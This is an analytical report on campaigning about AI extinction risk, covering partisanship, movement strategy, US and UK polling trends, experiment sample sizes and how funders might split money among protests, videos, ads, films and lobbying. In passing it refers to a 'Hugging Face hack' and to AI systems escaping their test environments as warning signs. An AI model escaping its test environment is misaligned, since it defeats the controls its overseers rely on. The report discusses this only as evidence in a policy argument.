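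It is easier to see how the attack hurt the movement than what caused it. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Fortune that when she landed, people were asking her about the attacker.

### Turning AI into a party issue

American voters disagree about climate change largely along party lines, and campaigners fear that AI risk could become partisan too. If one party adopted the warnings, supporters of the other might dismiss them without listening, and each new government could scrap its predecessor's rules.

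There are some signs that public alarm can make matters worse. When a White House adviser blames "doomers" for a firebombing, he encourages the president's supporters to associate concern about extinction with a hostile group. *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration was rebuffing calls for regulation even though technology executives had warned of catastrophe. President Trump's remarks have been less consistent. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

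Some campaigners are also building ties to the left. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at their institute's Berkeley offices. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, wants to unite people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres against unaccountable billionaires. Such a coalition might bring far more people to a march, but could also make the cause less welcoming to Republicans who admire successful business people.

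So far, though, politicians have not divided closely along party lines. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, after a campaign in which Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn were prominent. Bannon and Sanders have since backed the Future of Life Institute's cause. Leading the Future and Public First, the rival political funds in the midterms, each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026, but that money reflects a conflict more between industry and its critics than between Republicans and Democrats.

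Ordinary conservatives don't seem especially hostile to the warnings either. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives found catastrophe plausible once they had heard about the Hugging Face hack. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, an older study of 400 online participants and several follow-up samples, found that more conservative participants were more averse to the AI systems they read about, which might diagnose diseases or drive cars. This is weak evidence about attitudes to superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that conservatives are natural supporters of the industry.

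Partisan division is therefore a real possibility, though it has not happened yet. The warning sign would be a growing gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same poll question over several years. Campaigners can lower the risk by giving conservative and liberal speakers equal prominence and by keeping their demands separate from any wider programme that only one side supports.

### A movement that nobody can steer

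Even a movement with supporters in both parties might ask for the wrong things. Anton Leicht made this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, about two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. Good AI policy keeps changing as the technology does, he argues, but people join a movement because of a specific demand and judge its success by whether they get it, so they feel betrayed when the demand changes.

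His two examples of what campaigners might have asked for are a pause at the level of GPT-4, as the 2023 open letter did, and special rules for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. He considers both unworkable now. Companies can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, and a limit based on training alone would miss this.

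A movement also can't easily tell whether it is winning. Nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk the way road safety campaigners count deaths. If seat belt laws stop helping, those campaigners can move on to speed limits without seeming to abandon the cause. An apparent victory on AI may even do harm. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models but kept using them internally, the public might relax while the danger remained.

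Leicht expects other grievances to replace concern about extinction. Anger at big companies, environmental damage or inequality is easier to organise around, and politicians could satisfy it with rules that do little about superintelligence. Other causes have joined Pull the Plug's marches in London, but nobody has shown that they have replaced concern about extinction.

He also worries that organising support will make it look fake. By his account, the 99 senators took public opposition seriously because it seemed spontaneous. If well-funded safety groups had visibly built it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Marc Andreessen later accused the people around the creators' bootcamp of running on "dark money", which gives this worry some support.

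Another fear is that the public will blame experts for what protesters do. Radical groups can help moderates when people see the two as separate, but few people can tell AI safety groups apart. Krishnan's reaction to the Altman attack fits this prediction well, since he blamed "doomers" in general for the alleged actions of a man with no role in any of their organisations.

The best answer to Leicht draws partly on his own example, the failed ban on state laws. Public opposition helped to defeat the ban, so he and his opponents agree that such opposition matters but disagree about whether campaigners should organise it. Expert advocacy had produced Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded with little political damage to himself. McCoy adds that Congress will legislate on AI and that organised groups will shape the result, so a safety community that avoids politics will be left out.

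Experts who stay away from the public also struggle to earn trust. Transformer describes a survey in which 17 prominent figures in AI safety named the community's mistakes, and "being too insular" was among the most common answers. One of them, Richard Ngo, said that outsiders find it hard to trust a group's stated motives when its actions look the same as a deliberate pursuit of power. Leicht accepts that staying away from the public has drawbacks, and told Transformer that he didn't know how to close the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

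A movement also doesn't have to campaign for technical details. Leicht points out that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded because it united different people behind one demand, and he says AI safety has no goal as ambitious. A ban on superintelligence is now such a goal, and it doesn't depend on a particular compute threshold. Legislators could write the goal into law and leave a regulator to update the thresholds. But Brexit is also a warning, because Leave voters and politicians then argued for years about what leaving should mean. A public that wants superintelligence banned could be satisfied with a weak definition of it.

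Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific concern. He cites Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder for other causes to capture, and a scandal in one does less damage to the rest. They suit campaigners who want limited rules that may need to change. They seem less likely to create enough pressure for a ban, which would impose large costs on powerful companies. Neither side has tested its plan against the other's, so both still argue mostly from analogy.

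### Advertising AI's power

Anyone who warns that AI could destroy humanity is also telling people that it could become enormously powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it or invest in it. This has probably happened at least once. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Transformer also reports that early advocates had kept quiet to avoid starting a race.

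That example shows why caution made sense in 2014, but it is much less relevant now because everyone able to found an AI company has already heard of the opportunity. It also involves a book that reached a few rich and technically skilled people, whereas someone who sees a billboard isn't going to start an AI lab.

Critics also say that talk of extinction created the investment boom. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry. The order of events fits this explanation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the best-known public warnings followed in 2023.

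Governments may be the exception. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has called winning the "super intelligence race" a matter of national security. He was responding to an alleged spying case at OpenAI, so his remark doesn't show that campaigners gave him the idea. Still, an official who believes superintelligence is possible, but doesn't believe it would be uncontrollable, has a reason to want their country to build it first. Campaigners who describe its power should also explain why the winner could not control it.

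### False alarms and despair

An accurate warning about AI can still seem false a few years later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, the figure a Pull the Plug member gave at the London conference, and that the risk is about 1% each year. There is then a 95% chance that it will not have happened after five years, and many people who remember the warning will think it was false. If it does happen, nobody will be left to see that the campaigners were right.

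Campaigners can also lose trust when their warnings succeed in preventing harm. Programmers fixed most of the date errors known as the Y2K bug before 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the problem had never been serious. No study has measured how much trust AI campaigners lose when a predicted date passes without disaster, so the size of this danger is a guess. Titles such as *AI 2027* probably increase it, because readers may remember the year and forget how uncertain the forecast was. Campaigners can instead describe what to expect along the way, such as AI systems that escape their test environments. The Hugging Face hack then counts as evidence for the warning, years before anyone can judge its final claim.

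Repeated warnings might also wear people out. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. That isn't evidence of fatigue, since people may never have believed the warnings. The Mexican radio drama, which left its listeners more pessimistic, gives a little more reason for concern.

Sherman thinks it is harder to persuade people "that they can make a difference" than to persuade them that superintelligence is bad. If he is right, a campaign that keeps warning people without giving them anything to do will lose some it has already convinced. A researcher could test this by sending volunteers a warning every week for several months, also asking half of the volunteers to take a specific action, and recording who stops reading.

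## Has public opinion moved, and can any channel take the credit?

Americans became much warier of AI in 2023, and by most measures they are about as wary now. Fear that AI will end the human race faded in 2024 and returned in 2025. Campaigners were active for much of that time, but AI was also changing quickly and was constantly in the news, so polls alone can't show whether any channel made a difference. An experiment could, though it would need far more people than most campaigners might expect.

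### What the repeated questions show

To measure change, pollsters must ask the same question in the same words, because wording can affect the answers more than time does. In spring 2023, YouGov found that about 60% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) used more neutral wording and found 51% support. Few questions about AI have a long polling record. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and still listed the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the research.

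Four pollsters have each asked Americans a useful question about AI more than once. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results back to 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, and the Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether it does more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI could end the human race, and YouGov has repeated the question since.

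| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | Not given | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Not given | Not given | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% in late autumn | 37% in March, 43% in June | 45% in April |

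Pew's biggest change came just before the period in the table. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it has stayed within two points of that since. Gallup's figure rose in 2026, but only back to its 2023 level. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share in Gallup's surveys who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

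Fear of extinction was less stable. It fell ten points in about 20 months, to 36%, a figure that the trade website MarketingProfs reported from YouGov's data. By YouGov's April survey (YouGov, 2026), it had risen almost to its earlier level. Both changes are too large to be due to chance.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members volunteered to take surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left opt-in polls out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll suggested that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew's randomly recruited panel put the figure at 3%. The true level of concern about extinction may therefore differ from 45%. The trend is more reliable if the panel's bias stayed roughly the same.

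There is also a political split within the national figures. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction in 2023. By autumn 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, an early sign of the partisan divide that campaigners fear. The divide over AI in general is narrower. Roser notes that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in Pew's June 2026 survey.

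There is less evidence from Britain. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 7% chose robots or AI in February 2022 and 17% did in 2023. The government's technology department has started a large annual survey, but DSIT (2026) covers only the first year, so it can't show a trend. That survey included 30,698 people, and a second of the same size should be able to detect changes of little more than one percentage point.

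### Concern, belief and priority

Polls about extinction give very different results because they measure different things. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll said they were "concerned" about human survival. As Elsey and Moss point out, someone might say that because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible, or because they feel anxious about it. When they asked about likelihood in April 2023, 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% named nuclear war.

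Belief that AI could destroy humanity looks higher in 2026 than in 2023, but the recent polls asked different questions, so it may have risen a lot or hardly at all. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In a September poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

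Support for regulation was already high in April 2023, when 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three years later, 75% told YouGov they wanted more regulation. Support for a pause was 51% in Elsey and Moss's survey and 48% in the Politico poll. The questions were again worded differently, but there is no sign of a large increase. Trust in the government has fallen slightly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

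Salience has no comparable trend, but it is still low. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

According to one account of the Seismic Foundation's data, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who wrote Seismic's own paper, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Seismic ran the survey behind the paper only once, in June 2025, so at least one of the first account's two figures must come from somewhere else, probably from a different question. The claim that concern held steady is also weak, because it rests on separate surveys, including a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own in five countries.

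Grouping the answers differently could create a gap of this size by itself. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* counted 85% of Americans as concerned in 2025, including those who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them the figure is 58%, and 31% were "extremely" concerned. Campaigners would need to show that the questions and the grouping match before citing either the fall or the steady 60% as a trend.

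### What else could have changed people's minds

80,000 Hours says there has already been a "huge cascading shift in attitudes" as more people have spoken up about AI. The rise in 2023 seems to fit this claim, since the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence extinction statement both appeared between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT between those surveys, as OpenAI had released it only two weeks before the first one.

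On YouGov's question, concern was 46% in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement came out, and 43% when YouGov asked again in November. The statement left no visible increase, though it may have caused a rise that faded before November or prevented a steeper fall.

The outreach of the following years is no easier to credit with changing opinion. Between June 2025 and April 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, the Future of Life Institute began its advertising campaign and *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas. YouGov's figure rose from 43% to 45% over that period, which could easily be chance. A larger increase, from 37% to 43%, came in the spring of 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The *AI 2027* scenario was published that April, but six points represents about 16 million American adults, many times the number who visited its website in the first few weeks.

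News about jobs is a more likely cause of the general souring on AI. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points (Birnbaum, 2026). Stories about chatbots and teenage suicide also spread during those months, as did fights over data centres.

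People's own experience of AI could push opinion either way. About half of American adults now use chatbots, compared with a third in 2024, although Gottfried and colleagues changed the question slightly. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI every week expected it to be good for society, while 27% expected it to be bad. That suggests wider use should improve opinions of AI, unless people who already like AI are more likely to use it. But young adults use chatbots heavily, and their views of AI have worsened most.

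The AI incidents of summer 2026 and the companies' calls for a slowdown came too late to explain most of these changes. They also had little effect on general attitudes. The share of people answering "harm" to Quinnipiac's question was 55% in March and 53% in September, after the Hugging Face hack and the Anthropic researcher's resignation. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a three-point change could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. The incidents may have changed views about extinction more, especially among liberals.

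Party politics might explain the liberals' shift too. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. Donald Trump had returned to office in the meantime and backed rapid development. Some liberals may have grown more afraid of AI because they distrust the people in charge of it.

### How to isolate a channel's effect

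Suppose a group advertises in one state, and support there for limits on AI rises from 50% to 54%. If support also rises from 50% to 53% in similar states without the advertisements, the group can credit its campaign with only one of the four points, because the other three would probably have come anyway.

Campaigners make this mistake more likely by holding marches and promoting videos when AI is already in the news, because public concern often rises then even if the campaign has no effect. Asking people whether they saw the message doesn't solve the problem, because people who notice and remember a warning about AI may have been more worried to begin with. Flat polls are just as hard to interpret, since a campaign may have cancelled out the effect of the industry's advertising.

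In a good test, researchers randomly choose which people or places get the message. They survey opinions in both groups before the message, just after it and several weeks later, ideally asking the same people each time. They also count actions such as signatures.

Researchers testing television or billboard campaigns often have to randomise whole places rather than individuals, which requires a larger sample. People in the same town share local news and politics, so surveying a hundred of them provides less information than surveying a hundred people from different towns. If researchers survey 100 people in each town, and 1% of the variation in opinion lies between towns, they need about twice as many people in total as they would if they randomised individuals.

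A test needs fewer people if it surveys the same ones again. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, for example, researchers can halve the sample by adjusting for the earlier answers. Keeping people in a survey is feasible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 Americans about AI in late winter and reached 93% of them again that summer.

The later survey matters because effects can vanish quickly, as the gains from television advertising in Texas did. If an effect of four points halves every week, only a quarter of a point is left after four weeks, and a survey taken only on the first day would miss that decline. Pew's figures show that a change in mood can last for years, but people kept hearing about AI throughout that time, and a single advertisement or film gets no such reinforcement.

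### Do changed minds lead to action?

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of counting actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and gave a name and email address. Compared with a control group that talked to an AI about something non-political, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

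But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue worked very well for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

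Changing minds may still be useful. The correlations compare versions of a conversation, so they can't show whether a newly convinced person became more likely to sign. The second experiment had only eight versions, so its result is compatible even with a true correlation of 0.7. The researchers also paid people to take part, and signing a petition is easy. Still, a campaign that used an opinion survey to choose its message could have picked the one that was worst at collecting signatures.

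### How many people a test needs

The number of people in each group depends mostly on the size of the effect:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who agree when there is no campaign, and p₂ is the share who agree when there is one. The 1.96 means a campaign with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 means the test has an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real effect of this size.

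For a rise from 50% to 51%, the first part is 7.84, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, and the last part is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. The formula gives about 39,000 people in each group, the same number given earlier for testing an advertisement. The costs below assume $2.50 per participant.

| Rise to detect | People in each group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 | $196,000 |
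| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | $49,000 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 | $7,800 |
| 50% to 60% | 400 | $1,900 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. This is a serious problem outside the laboratory, where many people never see the message. If a video shifts its viewers' opinions by five points but only a tenth of the chosen group watches it, the group as a whole shifts by half a point. Detecting that would take about 157,000 people in each group.

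National polls are almost useless for judging a small campaign. Two polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect only a change of about six points or more, so a march or film would have to persuade some 16 million Americans for the change to show up reliably. A local group that surveys 300 people, half of whom have seen its leaflet, could miss an effect of ten points, so neither a disappointing nor a pleasing result would prove whether the leaflet worked.

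Small campaigns can measure their effect more easily by counting actions that few people would otherwise take. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who write to a legislator takes about 2,300 people per group, far fewer than are needed to detect a one-point rise from 50%. Groups with mailing lists can run such tests almost for free. If ControlAI sent one appeal to a random half of its 180,000 email subscribers and a different appeal to the rest, it could detect a difference between a 2% and a 2.2% response. Groups without a long list could run the same test and pool their results.

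## How should effort be divided among channels when their effects are unknown?

The table compares the main channels. "Reversibility" means how easily a campaigner can undo any harm. Several entries are judgements, since nobody has measured all the channels in the same way.

| Channel | Reach so far | Cost | Depth of attention | Main failure | Speed | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
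| Protests | Up to about 1,000 marchers; news audience unknown | Mostly volunteers' time | A headline or short clip, for most people | Disorder or violence puts people off | Days to weeks | Low if people come to link the cause with violence | Fair for huge peaceful protests, almost none for small ones |
| Online video | Millions of views for the biggest hits | Roughly 14 to 36 views per dollar | Seconds to half an hour | The same people watch everything | Days to months | Medium; creators can delete videos but not copies | Good on views, weak on belief and action |
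| Paid advertising | As many people as the budget allows | About 33 views per dollar online | A minute at most | Effects are small and fade | Days | High; an advertiser can stop at once | Strong for elections, none published for AI |
| Films | About 106,000 cinema tickets for *The AI Doc*; streaming audience unknown | Perhaps $20,000 for a short film, far more for a feature | Half an hour to two hours | Mostly sympathetic people choose to watch | Months to years | Low after release | Fair for other causes, with little lasting change |
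| Books | One bestseller; sales total unknown | More than the book earned, in that case | Hours | Mostly sympathetic people choose to read | Up to three years | Low after release | Weak; one poll at a book talk |
| Exhibitions and songs | Small | $25,000 in prizes for one song contest | Minutes | The message drifts to other worries | Months | High | Weak |

No channel does well in every column, and funders disagree about which weaknesses matter most.

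### Rival answers

One answer is to fund whichever channel has the best measured return. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a proposal from the San Francisco venue Mox, which works with Manifund, estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. It called this a chance for "attention arbitrage" and planned to pay twenty creators for three months. Abramovitch and Chen put a 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl at $8 million for 120 million viewers, or only about eight viewer-minutes per dollar.

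A funder who follows this rule can choose only among channels that someone has measured. Abramovitch and Chen hope to extend their method to books, articles and open letters, but they started with YouTube because its data were the easiest to get. Their figures are also averages, as they acknowledge. A donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve, and a famous channel with an excellent average may have no good use for more money.

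Michael Dickens looks instead for work that other donors neglect. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned him to survey the field. After reviewing 34 areas of work and 77 organisations, he concluded that policy advocacy and communication were neglected. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he said he would give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He wrote that he preferred political advocacy in the abstract, but he chose to fund protests because they get less money and because he found it very hard to tell from outside whether a lobbying group was any good.

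The gift supports more than protests. PauseAI US also employs a lobbyist and organises letter-writing campaigns, which Dickens thinks may be the most important thing it does. He counted the fact that the protests had not yet gained traction as weak evidence against them. In *AMA*, an appeal for donations, the group's founder, Elmore, gives a different reason to fund protests. If AI is so dangerous, people may ask "how come there aren't people in the streets?", and she argues that a protest removes that reason for doubt.

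Neglect is a reason to support a channel only if the channel works. Donors may have ignored protests out of snobbery, or because they saw a crowd of 30 people and reasonably concluded that protests weren't working. How neglected a channel is also changes quickly. Dickens was writing before the London marches grew from dozens of people to hundreds.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours (2026) suggests a channel that needs almost no money. He urges people to talk candidly about their fears with friends, family and colleagues, since people decide which views are reasonable partly by listening to those they trust. He recommends noticing who is starting to worry, sending them something good to watch, and explaining how one's own thinking changed. He seems right about trust, which advertisers and AI companies lack. But nobody has measured how often such conversations change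 a mind, and they are hard to produce in large numbers. If ControlAI asked its 180,000 email subscribers to speak to five people each, and the usual 2% did so, there would be 18,000 conversations.

These conversations compete more for volunteers' time than for donors' money, while outreach to legislators competes more directly for that money. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about three advisers, starting with no contacts, won 125 parliamentary supporters in the 16 months to May 2026. Each supporter took less than two weeks of one adviser's time, or about $3,200 if an adviser costs $100,000 a year. Zero Hour, a British climate campaign, took five and a half years to sign up 246.

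There are reasons to discount this result. Members of a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff wrote the assessment. Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which don't control national security. Supporters proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by May. Ministers, who have far more power than backbenchers, held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

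Legislators also need public support to do anything difficult. In the United States, the Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats from January, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 and 290. Wiblin (2026), in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks supporters of a strong AI bill would struggle to reach those numbers unless public concern grows. If he is right, briefing legislators won't be enough to produce such a law.

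The way channels depend on one another is one of the better arguments for spreading money across several. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff, who briefed lawmakers, worked with creators on 14 videos and ran a tool for writing to representatives (ControlAI 2026). García Martínez, who gave many of the British briefings, says in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) that constituents' emails made MPs more interested in the problem. The emails may therefore have won more support than the five to ten signatures they produced directly. A funder who judged each channel separately would misjudge their value.

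### When a trial is worth its cost

A funder who can't tell which channel is best can pay to find out. Suppose the funder has ten units of money and two channels to choose from. Channel A is certain to return one unit of benefit per unit of money. Channel B has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case it returns 3 per unit. Otherwise it is bad and returns −1, so it does harm.

On average B returns 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.6 per unit, so without more information the funder should put everything into A, for a return of 10.

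Suppose the funder spends two units on B as a trial, then puts the other eight into B if the results are good and into A if they are bad.

| B is really | Verdict | Return on the first 2 units | Return on the other 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Good | Bad | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Bad | Bad | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Bad | Good | −2 | −8 | −10 |

If the trial always reveals the truth, only the rows with totals of 30 and 6 are possible. The expected return is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 6 = 15.6, compared with 10 from deciding now. The difference of 5.6 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding.

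If the verdict is right only 70% of the time, all four rows can happen. The chance that B is good and the verdict says so is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the other chances follow in the same way:

0.28 × 30 + 0.12 × 14 + 0.42 × 6 + 0.18 × (−10) = 10.8

The trial still pays, but only just. At 60% accuracy it loses money:

0.24 × 30 + 0.16 × 14 + 0.36 × 6 + 0.24 × (−10) = 9.2

The funder loses at 60% accuracy because even a good verdict raises the chance that B is good only from 40% to 50%. At 50%, B returns an average of 1 per unit, the same as A, so the verdict never gives the funder a reason to prefer B. The two units would have done more good in A.

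In this example, the trial has to be right more than 65% of the time to be worth its cost. A cheaper trial can be slightly less accurate and still be worth running. The advertising experiment costed earlier would take 2.5% of an $8 million budget rather than 20%, so it would break even at just over 60% accuracy. But a trial that is right 60% of the time or less isn't worth running at any price, because it can't improve the decision.

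Before paying for a trial, a funder should ask which result would change the plan. A survey taken right after an advertisement might measure opinion that day very accurately but be little better than chance at predicting who will write to a legislator next year.

### Spreading the money

In the example, the tenth unit spent on a channel does as much good as the first. Real channels probably have diminishing returns. For instance, the first sponsored videos go to the most suitable creators, and later ones go to creators who are less interested in the subject or whose audiences have already heard about it.

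Suppose a channel's benefit grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that four times the money brings twice the benefit. If two channels are equally good, spending ten units on one returns √10, or 3.2, while spending five on each returns 2 × √5, or 4.5. If one channel is twice as effective as the other, the best plan is still to split the money, with eight units for the better channel and two for the weaker one. That returns 7.1, compared with 6.3 if the better channel gets everything.

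This argument applies to the field as a whole, and to a foundation large enough to use up a channel's best opportunities. A small donor doesn't have to split donations among channels. Dickens's $40,000 can hardly change the returns to protest, so he can sensibly give all of it to the group he thinks needs it most. If other donors have already overfunded videos, one large gift to a neglected channel makes the field's spending more balanced.

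Some channels have a minimum useful size, which is a reason not to spread effort too thinly. A march may need enough people to attract a reporter, and an advertiser may have to reach the same viewer several times. García Martínez describes a similar pattern in Parliament, where the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, numbers then rose steadily, and after 40 or 50 the existing supporters began to introduce their colleagues. If a funder had divided the same money among ten small parliamentary campaigns, none of them might have reached that point. It is less clear that growth kept accelerating. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 supporters in late July, about the same as in May, although the figure may have been out of date.

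### Channels that fail together

Dividing effort among several channels can keep one failure from ruining the whole effort, which is partly why investors spread their money. This works only if the channels don't all fail at once, and channels that share a reputation might fail together.

Suppose each of two channels has a 10% chance of a serious scandal in a given year. If the scandals are independent and each harms only one channel, the chance of losing both is 1%. But if the public can't tell the channels apart, a scandal in either discredits both, and the chance of losing both rises to 19%. Adding more channels then increases the risk, and with five the chance of losing them all is 41%.

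A scandal would rarely destroy everything, so these figures show the worst case. But the channels overlap a great deal. Michaël Trazzi leads marches and makes videos. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the best-known book, and the institute helped fund the creators' bootcamp. The Future of Life Institute has paid for advertisements, videos and a film prize. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, attention turned to PauseAI because the accused man had posted on its server. Transformer notes that PauseAI's American founder had spoken at the Stop the AI Race protest the month before, so a reporter could easily have connected the accused man to that group as well.

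A funder who wants to keep one group's mistakes from discrediting the others should therefore vary the speakers as well as the channels. A protester's recklessness would probably not damage the credibility of a trade union, a church or a science presenter with an established audience. Funding five groups of friends in San Francisco and London provides much less protection, even if one makes films and another organises marches. The drawback is that independent speakers say what they think, as Hank Green did.

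### Little time and lasting harm

A trial takes time, and some campaigners think very little is left. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, says humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, after which people could no longer control or switch off the most advanced AI. She accepts it may take longer.

In the earlier example, suppose the trial takes a year, and there is some chance that by then the remaining eight units can no longer do any good. A perfect trial is still better than putting everything into A today if that chance is below about 39%. A trial that is right 70% of the time is better only if the chance is below about 8%. Someone who shares Rodriguez's fears would therefore do better to skip a year-long trial of mediocre accuracy.

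Funders who think time is short can still run some tests, since an experiment on a mailing list takes only days. Urgency is also a reason against funding books and feature films that nobody has started yet. But a funder who spends everything in 2027 and turns out to be wrong about the timing will have nothing left for 2028.

Lasting harm is another reason for caution. In the example, a bad B wastes money and does some damage, but A works as well as before. Suppose instead that a bad B permanently halves what A can achieve, perhaps because a reckless stunt makes people distrust every later advertisement. The perfect trial is still worth running, with an expected return of 13.2. The trial with 70% accuracy now returns only 9.1, so the funder would do better not to try B.

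Trying a risky action, such as a stunt, can itself do lasting damage, so it makes sense to look for a safer test first. Researchers can show a few thousand people a mock news report about the stunt before anyone carries it out. Campaigners can also postpone a risky action but can't undo it, so actions with lasting effects should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than a leaflet or a video.

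The standard for risky actions can't be infinitely high, because waiting may also be irreversible. If campaigners reject every such action until a decision about superintelligence has passed, they can't go back and influence it. This argument is stronger the more likely an action is to help, and it doesn't justify a tactic that probably makes things worse, even in an emergency.

### When the most optimistic group decides

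So far the example has had a single funder. In practice dozens of groups decide separately, and any one of them can affect the reputation of all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this situation. The curse is that when many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value takes it, even if everybody has good intentions.

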